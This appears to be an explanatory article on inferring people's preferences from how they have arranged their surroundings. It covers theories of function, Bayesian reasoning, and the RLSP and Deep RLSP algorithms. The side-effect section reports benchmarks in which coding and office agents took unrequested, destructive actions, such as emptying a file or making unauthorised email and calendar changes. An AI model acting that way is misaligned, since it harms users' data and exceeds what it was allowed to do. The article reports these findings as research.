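# Inferring human goals from how people have reshaped their environments

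## What it means to read goals from surroundings

A stranger who walks into a room and sees an elaborate house of cards will take care not to knock it down, without being asked. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, use this example to ask where such knowledge comes from. They answer that the house did not build itself, so somebody must have put a lot of effort into it, and people rarely do that for something they don't care about. Even a visitor who wants to knock the house down can tell that this would be destructive. Experience doesn't explain this knowledge, since the stranger has probably never been in this situation before, and neither does evolution, since early humans did not come across giant card houses.

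*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) claims that a robot that starts work where people have been living starts in a state "already optimized for what humans want", and presents an algorithm based on that idea. A safer claim is that people, like the many other organisms that engage in what biologists call niche construction, have changed their surroundings partly to suit themselves. *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, also by Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), describes chores as the ways in which people want their house to differ from how it is now. People also produce things nobody wants, such as a sink full of dirty dishes.

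AI developers usually learn what people want by asking them to demonstrate a task, pick the better of two outputs, or score an output. All of this takes human effort. Lindner and Shah report that teaching one simulated robot to run forward took 750 human comparisons of video clips. Feedback for language models costs more. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at about $500,000. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that good human data for the later stages of training costs more than the extra computing those stages need. To reduce this expense, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, have a language model do a first pass and ask people to annotate only selected items.

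The better argument for reading goals from surroundings is that people easily forget to state preferences their surroundings already satisfy, as Shah and colleagues observe. Someone who sends a robot to fetch a book does not think to add that the card house should stay up, but the standing card house is evidence of that preference. Cost alone is a weaker argument because human data has cheaper substitutes. Lambert notes that many new teams use judgements from other AI systems instead.

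### Traces, preferences and by-products

A *trace* is any lasting physical effect of past action, from crumbs on a floor to a motorway. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much someone wants them, and a *goal* is an outcome that ranks high enough for the person to act to bring it about. The difference matters because a preference leaves no trace if the person never acts on it, as when someone would prefer a tidy bookshelf but never tidies it.

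AI researchers often represent what an agent wants with a *reward function*, a formula that scores states of the world. A household's reward function might add 1 for every clean plate and subtract 50 for a collapsed card house. These numbers give more information than a ranking because they also specify how many clean plates would make up for a collapsed card house.

A *by-product* is a feature that exists because of something else, though no one aimed at it and no process selected for it. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between what is merely "selected" and what is "selected for". Someone who buys a blue kettle because it boils fast has selected a blue kettle, but has selected it for its speed. By-products are common in houses. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Millikan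 uses this example to show that a physical object alone does not determine which of its effects an analyst should explain. A robot with only a list of those effects would have no grounds for ranking the clean clothes above the rattle.

### The mug that holds pens

*Use, Purpose, and Function* (Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal, 2020), a paper by two archaeologists, distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably, with the example of a coffee mug that holds pens. *Use* is what somebody did with the object, in this case putting pens in it. *Purpose* is what somebody intended. The maker meant the mug for coffee, and the present owner means it for pens. *Function*, in the paper's narrow sense, is what the object is able to do, and a mug can hold coffee, pens or loose change.

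The word "function" has more than one meaning. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal first describe a mug whose function is "to hold pens and not coffee", and only later limit the term to technical capability. Philosophers often use it in a stronger sense, to mean what people made or kept an object to do. Readers usually need the context to tell which sense a writer intends.

Keeping the terms separate also helps show whose goals we are inferring. The pens are evidence about the present owner's goals, while the handle is evidence about the goals of the buyers the manufacturer had in mind, who may have wanted something different.

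Counting what people do with a thing is an unreliable way to tell what it is for. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton (2020) cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten ended up holding papers together, and mentions the fire extinguisher in her kitchen, which has never put out a fire. An observer who counted uses would conclude that the extinguisher is worthless to her. Asking the maker is also unreliable. Edison thought of the phonograph mainly as a machine for dictation and similar jobs, with music almost an afterthought, and the designers of cigarette-lighter sockets for cars did not foresee that drivers would plug other devices into them.

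### Two accounts of function

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means for a thing to have a function. On the *historical* account, which Ruth Millikan developed, a thing is for whatever effect explains why its kind was made or kept. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition with two ways for an item to have the function F. The item can be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist because they did. Or it can be produced as a means to F by something whose own function is to bring about F, which is how a brand-new tool can get a function from its inventor's intention. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why there are hearts. *Function and Teleology* makes the same point with windshield wipers, which are on the car because they can clear water.

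Eaton extends this account to ordinary objects. The table fork developed gradually as makers and users kept and copied the variants that speared and carried food better. An object's function can also change while its form stays the same. Breeders once selected basset hounds for long ears that trap scent, and today they keep the ears long because people find them cute.

Robert Cummins's *causal-role* account leaves history out. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines the function of a part as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. More exactly, the function of *x* in a system *s* is to do φ, relative to an explanation of how *s* manages to do ψ, if *x* can do φ in *s* and the explanation correctly appeals to that ability. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body. The definition also applies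 to things without any purpose. Millikan points out that clouds, under this definition, have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, though they weren't put there to do it.

The accounts disagree about another example from Cummins. An ancient building collapses, and a large fragment of stone falls onto a zodiac mosaic and sticks there. Local people tell the time by its shadow for centuries. Then a visitor, seeing no sign of the old room, assumes that somebody designed the stone as a sundial. On the causal-role account, the visitor is right about the function, because the shadow explains how the locals know the hour. The historical account gives the stone no such function, because nobody placed it there to cast a shadow and it is not a copy of an earlier sundial. That answer might change if the locals had cleared away the rest of the rubble and left this piece because they told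 the time by it. The shadow would then explain why the stone is still there, much as cuteness now explains the basset's ears.

The two accounts disagree in the opposite direction about a can opener too damaged to open cans. Its function is still to open cans on the historical account, but not on Cummins's definition, which requires an ability that the opener lacks. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that an account like Cummins's can allow for malfunction.

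Millikan regards both notions as useful and thinks one explains why a thing is there while the other explains how a system works. Inferring goals requires both. An object's history may reflect what somebody wanted, and its causal role helps show what people would lose if a robot tidied it away. The locals would miss their stone whether or not anyone had planned it.

### From wants to traces, and back

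The inference depends on a chain of causes. A person wants some outcome, believes that a certain action will bring it about, and acts, which changes the surroundings. Belief is the easiest link to overlook. Cummins remarks that even in a designed object, at most the designer's belief that a part will work helps to put it in place, and that belief may be false. A householder who nails a horseshoe over the door wants good luck and believes the horseshoe will bring it. An observer who ignored that belief would conclude that the householder just wants a horseshoe over the door.

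The observer sees only the end of the chain and has to work back. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do so. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after one has seen the evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. With *w* for a hypothesis about what someone wants and *s* for the observed state of the surroundings:

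P(w | s) = P(s | w) × P(w) / P(s)

The vertical bar means "given". For two rival hypotheses, P(s) cancels out:

P(w₁ | s) / P(w₂ | s) = [P(s | w₁) / P(s | w₂)] × [P(w₁) / P(w₂)]

The term in the first square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. As an invented example, suppose a card house is standing in one in ten rooms where the occupant wants one, and in one in ten thousand rooms where nobody cares. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If the odds beforehand were 1 to 200 that the occupant of this room wants a card house standing, seeing one raises them to 5 to 1. A loose pack of cards on the table would be about as probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it would barely change the odds.

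The hard part is P(s | w), the probability that a person with given wants would have left the room like this. A room can reach its present state by many routes, so Shah and colleagues add them up:

P(s | w) = Σ P(h | w), summed over every history *h* that ends in *s*

To put a probability on each history, the observer must know how people choose, what options they had, and how the world changes by itself.

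Traces of people's actions are informative about their goals only to the extent that goals guide actions. If people acted at random, the card house would not be evidence that anyone wanted to build it, and if they never made mistakes, every sock on the floor would be where its owner wanted it. Real people fall somewhere in between, so the observer must estimate how often they choose the worse option and how much effort they will make for a small gain. The available options also matter, because a bed under the window is weak evidence that someone likes morning light if the bed fits nowhere else.

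An observer also needs to know which changes happen without people. Dust settles and ivy climbs without human help, but cards do not stack themselves. Shah and colleagues warn that without this knowledge, it is hard to tell whether people created a given feature. In an example from Cummins, a bowl-shaped hollow in a huge stone may serve to hold holy water, although a glacier left it there.

Even an observer who knew all this would face *equifinality*, where different histories lead to the same final state. This is often harmless, since whether someone built the card house on Monday or Tuesday makes no difference to what they wanted. It becomes a problem when the histories involve different wants and are about equally probable. The mug on the desk may belong to someone who gave up coffee, or to a coffee drinker with too many mugs. If both would leave pens in a mug equally often, the likelihood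 ratio is 1, and the mug doesn't help the observer tell them apart. Even knowing the actions may not be enough, since one or two actions could serve many goals, as Shah and colleagues point out.

Millikan describes the extreme case, a molecule-for-molecule double of a living thing that came together by accident. On her account, the double's heart would have no purpose, and examining the heart could not reveal this. Cummins's visitor faced a milder version of the same problem, because a piece of broken wall near the stone, or the outline of the old room in the ground, would have been enough to correct the mistake.

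## An unbroken vase: learning what not to disturb from the state of a room

Alice asks her robot to go to the purple door on the far side of a room. A vase stands on the floor between the robot and the door, and the robot's reward function gives points only for being at the door. The shortest route runs through the vase, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that the robot can predict that the vase will break. It takes the route anyway because its reward function doesn't score a broken vase lower than an intact one.

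Shah and colleagues use this room to test Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm meant to infer Alice's unstated preferences from the state of the room when the robot arrives. If she hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have walked into it at some point. The 2019 tests take place in gridworlds, simulated floor plans where a person or robot moves one square at a time. They are a proof of concept, and the simulated robot starts with far more information than a real household robot would have.

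### The side-effect problem

A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its goal but that the goal doesn't require. The side-effect problem is how to prevent harmful side effects without listing them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize the robot for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to anticipate every such accident. If the reward function covers only the box, the robot may wreck anything else in the room for a tiny gain in speed.

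Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served. To serve more dishes, it might track dirt and oil onto the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, or carry on serving during a power cut. The designer wants none of this but did not think to rule it out.

Current AI agents cause similar damage to files and calendars. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a script that appends one file to another without duplicating text when run again. One solution avoided duplication by emptying one of the two files, which nobody had asked the agent to do. Across 150 such tasks, agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. The rate of harm in everyday use must be lower, because the researchers built the benchmark from tasks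 on which weaker agents had already done harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower figures for office work. Eleven language models handled 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and made changes the user had not authorised in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. These tasks contained traps too, such as two emails with the same subject line. For tasks with a clear request, the figure was 4.1%.

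### Making change costly

One remedy is to penalize an agent for changing things. The simplest penalty grows with the difference between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes it did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, with a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is an irreversible change.

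The designer can instead compare the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. This comparison creates a different problem when the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot collects its reward for lifting the vase off the belt and then puts it back to bring the world closer to that outcome.

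The designer must also decide how to measure a change. One measure asks only whether the robot could still get back to the comparison state, and gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which looks at how many states the robot has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N possible states *x*

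Here *s* is the present state, *s′* is the comparison state, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from *s* to *x*. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable. The robot multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and subtracts it from its task reward. With a suitable weight, a robot that has to make an omelette will still break the eggs, since it cannot earn the large reward otherwise, but it will walk around a vase if the detour adds only a few steps.

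Shah and colleagues object that such a penalty covers every irreversible effect, including those that people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot that buys coffee, although its owner would rather it made some, because making coffee would affect the water and the coffee maker. The formula for relative reachability has no term for people's preferences. It protects the vase only because a broken vase can't be mended, and it would also protect a cobweb that the robot couldn't put back.

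Amodei and colleagues had already argued that side effects should be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. RLSP uses this idea to infer what to preserve. If the room is worth preserving because Alice arranged it, the robot can work out which parts she must have arranged, or taken care of, for the room to look as it does.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

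RLSP adapts *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the agent learns how to act. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

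The task has no unique solution, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a perfectly rational person might do. The version that Shah and colleagues build on, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes as little as possible by choosing the most random behaviour that matches the observations. "Causal" means that only the randomness in the person's choices counts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that ordinary entropy would also include randomness in the world, which the person doesn't control.

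To write this down, the designer first chooses some *features*, which are numbers that describe a state. In Alice's room they are the number of broken vases, whether she is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + … = θ·f(s)

The weights θ represent what Alice wants. If the weight on broken vases is −5, each broken vase reduces her reward by 5 points for every time step it lies there. Inferring her reward function means finding these weights.

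The method also needs a model of how people choose. It assumes that Alice is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with some randomness. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward she can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on in her usual way, including a bonus that the model gives for randomness. The probability that she takes the action is then

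π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over every action *b* open to her

If two routes to the door differ by 0.1 points, Alice takes the better one about 52% of the time. If they differ by 5 points, she takes it more than 99% of the time. So she may take a slightly worse route, but she almost never walks through a vase that she values highly.

Rawat and Rust report that a method using this kind of model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample of Pittsburgh taxi journeys. The researchers who tested it could observe the taxis driving, but Alice's robot can't watch her act because it arrives after she has finished.

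### Simulating the past

Suppose Alice has acted for T time steps (the *planning horizon*) when the robot arrives at time 0. Her history *h* is the series of states and actions from s₋ₜ, the state when she began, to s₀, the state the robot observes. Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a method that would be far too slow to use. The robot simulates what Alice would have done under every possible reward function and keeps the functions that tend to produce the room's current state.

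RLSP gets a similar result with less work. Given some weights θ, the probability of one complete history is a product of three kinds of term:

P(h | θ) = P(start) × Π π(action | state, θ) × Π P(next state | state, action)

These are the probability of the starting state, the probability of each choice Alice made, and the probability that the world responded as it did. Only the second depends on θ. The robot has not seen the history, so it sums P(h | θ) over every history that ends in s₀, as in the previous section. The result is P(s₀ | θ), the likelihood of the observed room.

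RLSP searches for the weights that maximize this probability. It starts with a guess and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that increases the logarithm of the probability fastest. That direction is the *gradient*, written ∇.

The gradient has a simple form. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇ ln P(s₀ | θ) equals Σ ∇P(h | θ) / P(s₀ | θ). For the same reason, each ∇P(h | θ) equals P(h | θ) × ∇ ln P(h | θ). And P(h | θ) divided by P(s₀ | θ) is just the probability of that history given the observed room. Together these give

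∇ ln P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(h | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln P(h | θ)

RLSP therefore calculates how each possible past would change the weights if it were the true one, then averages these changes. Pasts that are more likely explanations of the room count for more in the average.

The remaining term is the gradient for a single past. If each action has only one possible outcome, this gradient is each feature's total along that past minus the total expected under the current weights from the same starting point. Where outcomes depend on chance, Shah and colleagues add a correction so that Alice gets neither credit nor blame for luck. For the vase, suppose the algorithm starts with all weights at zero, so the simulated Alice moves at random and spends an average of, say, three time steps in a room with a broken vase. The real vase is intact and broken vases can't be mended, so the total is zero in every past that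 fits the evidence. The gradient for broken vases is therefore zero minus three, and the algorithm lowers their weight.

With the lower weight, the simulated Alice walks around the vase more often and the difference shrinks. It never quite disappears, because she still breaks the vase now and then, so the weight would keep falling without limit if RLSP relied on the evidence alone. RLSP prevents this with a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the room, which makes extreme weights improbable. If a vase gathers dust whatever Alice wants, the two totals are equal and the weight on dust doesn't change. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the general point in terms of effort. Few reward functions would lead Alice to make the effort to keep a vase intact, whereas nearly all of them are consistent with a dusty vase.

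With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, Alice's past could be any of about 95 trillion sequences of actions. RLSP avoids listing them by using *dynamic programming*, which stores and reuses partial results. A backward pass through time computes how Alice would choose in each state and what features she could expect from there. A forward pass then computes how probable each state is at each step, along with the running total for the gradient. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it still requires a complete list of the states.

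### How much an intact vase tells the robot

A simpler model, with illustrative figures that do not come from the experiments, shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a person who is indifferent to the vase breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step, and a person who cares about it never does. With an indifferent person, the vase survives 10 steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and 50 steps with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the vase is intact, the likelihood ratio in favour of caring is therefore about 2.9 after 10 steps and about 194 after 50. A robot that began with even odds would be 74% sure that the person cares after 10 steps and more than 99% sure after 50.

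If the caring person is a little clumsy and breaks the vase with probability 0.01 per step, the likelihood ratio after 50 steps drops from 194 to about 117, which is still strong evidence. The opportunity to break the vase matters much more. A vase on a shelf too high for anyone to reach survives with probability 1 whether or not anyone cares about it, so the ratio is 1 after any number of steps.

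RLSP derives the risk of breakage from the floor plan instead of using a fixed probability like the 0.1 in this example. An indifferent Alice breaks the vase if it stands on a convenient route and otherwise leaves it alone.

### The test rooms

Each test has a true reward function, which covers everything Alice wants, and a specified one, which usually leaves something out. RLSP infers weights from the starting state, and the robot acts on the sum of the two sources:

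θ(final) = θ(inferred) + λ × θ(specified)

The number λ sets how much weight the instruction gets relative to the inferred reward. The robot needs the instruction because the inferred reward alone would usually make it stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the room's current state, so it gives that state a very high score.

Shah and colleagues compare RLSP with three baselines. The first robot follows only the specified reward. The second is penalized whenever the features differ from their starting values. The third uses a version of relative reachability that compares the present state with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. In the results below, RLSP is given the correct starting point for Alice. The researchers tuned λ for every method that uses it, which they could do because they had written the true reward functions themselves. Those functions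 would not be available for tuning a robot in someone's home.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
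| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with the vase, three of the four robots walk around the vase, and the one that only follows instructions does not. RLSP also gives a small positive weight to standing on carpets, although Alice has no preference for them, because the few routes that fit the evidence happen to cross them.

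In the next test, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that is penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, because the "train location" feature stops changing once the train is broken. Relative reachability avoids this mistake because a broken train can never run again. RLSP also avoids it, and gives no weight to any particular location because the train would have moved around the track whatever Alice wanted.

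In the apple test, the specified reward is zero. There are three apple trees and a basket that was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The two robots with penalties leave the apples on the trees, because a penalty can only discourage actions and nothing rewards picking apples. RLSP infers Alice's goals from the fact that two apples have moved from the trees to the basket, which is much more likely if she wanted them there than if she wandered about at random. It gives a positive weight to apples in the basket and a negative one to apples on trees, so the robot continues the harvest.

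The battery test uses a toy train that cannot break but stops after ten time steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and one is left. In the easy version, the instruction mentions both the running train and the purple door. In the hard version, it mentions only the door, so the robot must infer that the train should keep running. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect. In the hard version, nothing in the instruction outweighs them, so the robot leaves the last battery unused. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice put the battery in the train, which suggests she wants it to keep running. The robot then delivers the last battery to the train and otherwise waits at the door.

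RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries. She used one up, and the room would look almost the same whether she wanted to get rid of it or to run the train. This is an example of equifinality, and RLSP handles it by dividing the credit between the two explanations. The mistake does no harm in this test because the only way to get rid of a battery is to put it in the train. In a house with a dustbin, a robot with the same weights might throw the spare batteries away.

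### The vase that Alice never passed

RLSP fails in the last room, where the two penalties succeed. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and the vase is far from any sensible route to her goal, so she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, as with the vase on the high shelf. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase, which stands on its route.

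The inference is reasonable, since the room contains almost no evidence about how Alice feels about that vase, but it becomes a problem when the robot acts on it. A weight of zero can mean that Alice had many chances to break the vase and her behaviour showed indifference, or that she never had a chance. RLSP returns a single best estimate of each weight, so the robot cannot tell these situations apart. Shah and colleagues also tried a sampling method that estimates how probable each set of weights is. It was slower and noisier than RLSP, and in their experiments they reduced its output to an average. They suggest that later work could use the full range of estimates to find the features that remain uncertain and ask Alice about them.

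The result changes when the robot is not given Alice's starting point and instead uses a *uniform prior*, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely. Some of the simulated Alices now begin at the purple door, and their shortest route to the black door runs through the vase. Since the vase is intact, the algorithm infers that Alice probably avoids vases, and the robot avoids it too. Shah and colleagues find it counterintuitive that less knowledge leads to better behaviour. They attribute this to the algorithm considering more varied pasts, which keeps it from overinterpreting the few that fit a known beginning and end.

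The improvement is partly luck. Alice actually started in the corner, so the robot treated the intact vase as evidence by counting chances to break it that she never had. It would have spared the vase even if she had been indifferent to it. Still, a real robot will rarely have a record of how the room looked before its owner changed it, so the uniform prior is the more realistic assumption.

It also does little harm elsewhere. In the room with the vase, the penalty for breakage shrinks because some of the simulated Alices start where they cannot break anything. The odd liking for carpets almost disappears. The weight on apples in the basket also falls, because one or two apples may have been there from the beginning, in which case Alice picked fewer and presumably wanted them less. The robot still harvests the apples and delivers the battery in both versions of the battery test.

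### How long Alice has been at work

The robot also needs a value for T, the number of steps Alice has taken. Shah and colleagues gave RLSP wrong values of T and measured how much of the true reward the robot still earned.

If the robot assumes too low a T, it learns less than it could, because a few steps could be consistent with almost any goal. In the illustration above, a robot that assumed 10 steps when the true number was 50 would calculate a likelihood ratio of 2.9 instead of 194.

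If the value is too high, RLSP still learns what the robot should leave alone, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at learning what the robot should do. Two apples in a basket after a short time suggest that Alice wants apples, but if she had 100 time steps and picked only two, she can't have wanted them much. In the battery test, a train still running on a single battery after 100 steps must have received it very recently. Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step to put it in, and hardly any reward function would make her do that.

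Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong T does no harm, because performance falls gradually towards what the robot would have achieved with the specified reward alone. That holds for their gridworlds but seems less safe as a general rule, because a T that is too high also makes the robot too confident. A robot that assumed an object had gone undisturbed for 50 steps, when it had been only 10, would treat weak evidence that Alice cares about the object as nearly conclusive, and might refuse to move something she had never got round to moving. The researchers worry more about values that are too low, because people make long plans with many stages, and a robot that considers only the last part of such a plan might infer the wrong goal.

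### What the robot must have before it starts

RLSP needs a list of every possible state of the room and the probability of each change from one state to another, which no household robot has in full. A gridworld has few enough states for this, but a room with 20 objects that could each be in ten places has 10²⁰ arrangements. Rawat and Rust note the same restriction for the classic maximum-entropy methods from which RLSP descends. A robot also cannot learn how the world works from a single look at it. Shah and colleagues suggest that it could learn this while acting and revise its view of the past as its model improves. A later section describes how Lindner and Shah then replaced the hand-made features and exhaustive simulation with neural networks.

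By hand-making a feature for the number of broken vases, the designers singled out breakage as one of the few things Alice might care about. The algorithm only had to infer whether she did and how much. In a real room, she might care about the order of the books, the angle of a lamp or a drawer being locked, and somebody would have to provide a feature for each. RLSP also assumes that Alice predicts the results of her actions as accurately as the robot does, so it can't separate what she wanted from what she wrongly believed.

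Even a correct inference may conflict with the instruction. If Alice's room is messy, RLSP will infer that she doesn't much want a tidy one, but she may then ask the robot to tidy up. Adding the inferred reward to the instructed one is a crude compromise. Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the robot's initial guess about what Alice wants, then adjusting it based on the state of the room. This performed about equally well, but it awkwardly assumes that Alice was already acting on something close to the instruction. People mostly give a robot instructions because they want something to change, so the instruction will differ predictably from what they were doing before.

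A better solution might be to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was working on, such as getting to the black door, and the conditions she kept to on the way, such as leaving vases whole. The robot could then ignore her old task and respect the conditions. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that data from several people might make the split possible, since people have different tasks but mostly agree that vases should be left whole. They had not built such a system, and they also consider having the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants. Without one of these approaches, a robot that can infer a task from a room, as it did successfully with the apples, may carry out that task when she has asked for another.

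The method cannot infer some preferences. People want the atmosphere to contain enough oxygen to breathe, and it does, but Shah and colleagues note that this is in spite of human actions rather than because of them. An algorithm that infers preferences from the effects of human choices would therefore give breathable air no weight. The researchers expect this to matter little for household robots, which cannot change the atmosphere, but more for AI systems with much greater capabilities.

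## A simulated robot balancing on one leg: scaling the method, and what scale leaves unsettled

The Cheetah is a two-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Suppose someone sees it balancing on its front leg. Very few ways of moving end in that position, so Lindner and Shah argue that an observer can conclude the Cheetah "prefers" to balance. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, makes this kind of inference without the complete list of states that the original RLSP needed, and it works on much larger problems than Alice's room. But it still assumes that whoever produced the state was fairly good at getting what they wanted, which simulation can't check.

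### Sampling the past instead of listing it

A robot's joints move continuously, so nobody can list all its states. Rounding each position and velocity to one of ten values doesn't help much, because a robot with 17 of them would still have 10¹⁷ states.

Deep RLSP samples a few hundred likely pasts instead. To simulate the future, a program alternates between a policy, which picks an action, and a model of the world, which predicts the next state. Deep RLSP runs both in reverse. An *inverse policy* looks at a state and guesses which action came just before it. An *inverse dynamics model* takes that action and the state it led to, and guesses the state before. By alternating between them, the algorithm can work back from the balancing Cheetah to the way it launched itself onto its front leg. The probability of a past is

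P(past | s₀, θ) = Π P(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, θ) × P(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁), multiplied over the steps from −1 back to −T

The first factor is the inverse policy and the second is the inverse dynamics model. Neither depends on any state beyond the next one, because once the next state is known, later states give no further information about what came before.

To update the weights θ, the algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way. It then goes to the point where each of these pasts began, simulates forwards with a policy that suits the current weights, and adds up the features again. The update is the difference:

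change in θ ∝ average features of the backward runs − average features of the forward runs

The algorithm makes the same comparison that RLSP made for Alice's vase, but estimates both totals from samples. The totals can differ because only the backward runs have to end in the observed state. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs match. Lindner and Shah leave out RLSP's correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation and averages zero.

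Deep RLSP also learns its own features. It can't learn them from the observed state, because a single state contains too little information about which features matter. A neural network used to represent the whole reward might assign one point to that exact state and zero to every other. So the algorithm learns features that summarize states in general beforehand, and uses the observed state only to set the weights on those features.

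| Component | What it computes | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature function | 30 numbers that summarise a state | A network learns to compress states from random movement so that a second network can reconstruct them |
| Policy | How the robot would act under the current weights | Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, to match the Boltzmann-rational model |
| Inverse policy | The action that led to a state | Supervised learning on the current policy's actions |
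| Inverse dynamics model | The state before an action | Supervised learning on 1,000 runs of random movement |
| Forward dynamics | The state after an action | None, because the simulator supplies it |

Random movement isn't always good enough as training data. In one test, the robot has to keep a pole upright, but a pole that moves at random soon falls, leaving the inverse dynamics model with no examples of a balanced one. The researchers added runs from an expert policy that could already do the task, so some of the training data showed the skill the algorithm was supposed to infer.

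Errors in the inverse models accumulate with each backward step. The researchers therefore started by simulating one step into the past and gradually extended this to ten. Results got worse when they tried 30. Ten steps cover about half a second of the Cheetah's movement, far less than the years a family may have spent arranging its kitchen.

The inverse models also ignore where the agent began. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, the flight she probably took depends on whether she set off from New York or Tokyo, but Deep RLSP can't take her starting city into account. In return, its designers no longer need to know how long she has been acting.

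### What the Cheetah and the Hopper learned

With the hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved just like RLSP in the gridworlds. In the new tests, which used MuJoCo, the researchers trained a policy on a true reward, such as running forward, and gave Deep RLSP only 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's runs. They then trained a new policy on the reward Deep RLSP inferred and scored that policy on the true reward.

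The paper compares Deep RLSP with two other methods. AverageFeatures rewards the robot for being in states that resemble the observed ones, without simulating the past. GAIL, an established method for imitating demonstrations, received more information than Deep RLSP because each state came with the action taken and the state that followed. The table gives average scores over three runs for the Cheetah and the Hopper, a one-legged robot.

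| Task | States observed | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, forward | 1 | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, forward | 50 | 13,236 | 6,078 | 4,504 | −54 |
| Cheetah, backward | 1 | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Cheetah, backward | 50 | 13,361 | 7,588 | 11,616 | 2,113 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 1 | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
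| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 50 | 3,274 | 72 | 65 | 501 |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 1 | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |
| Hopper, falls cost points | 50 | 3,363 | 1,667 | 2,078 | 508 |

From a single state, Deep RLSP got the Cheetah to run forward, scoring about a third as much as a policy trained on the true reward. The Hopper hopped but kept falling over, which ended the run. GAIL's Hopper scored better on this version of the task by standing still or falling slowly. The researchers noticed that the videos looked better than the scores, so they added a version in which the Hopper loses points for falling but the run continues.

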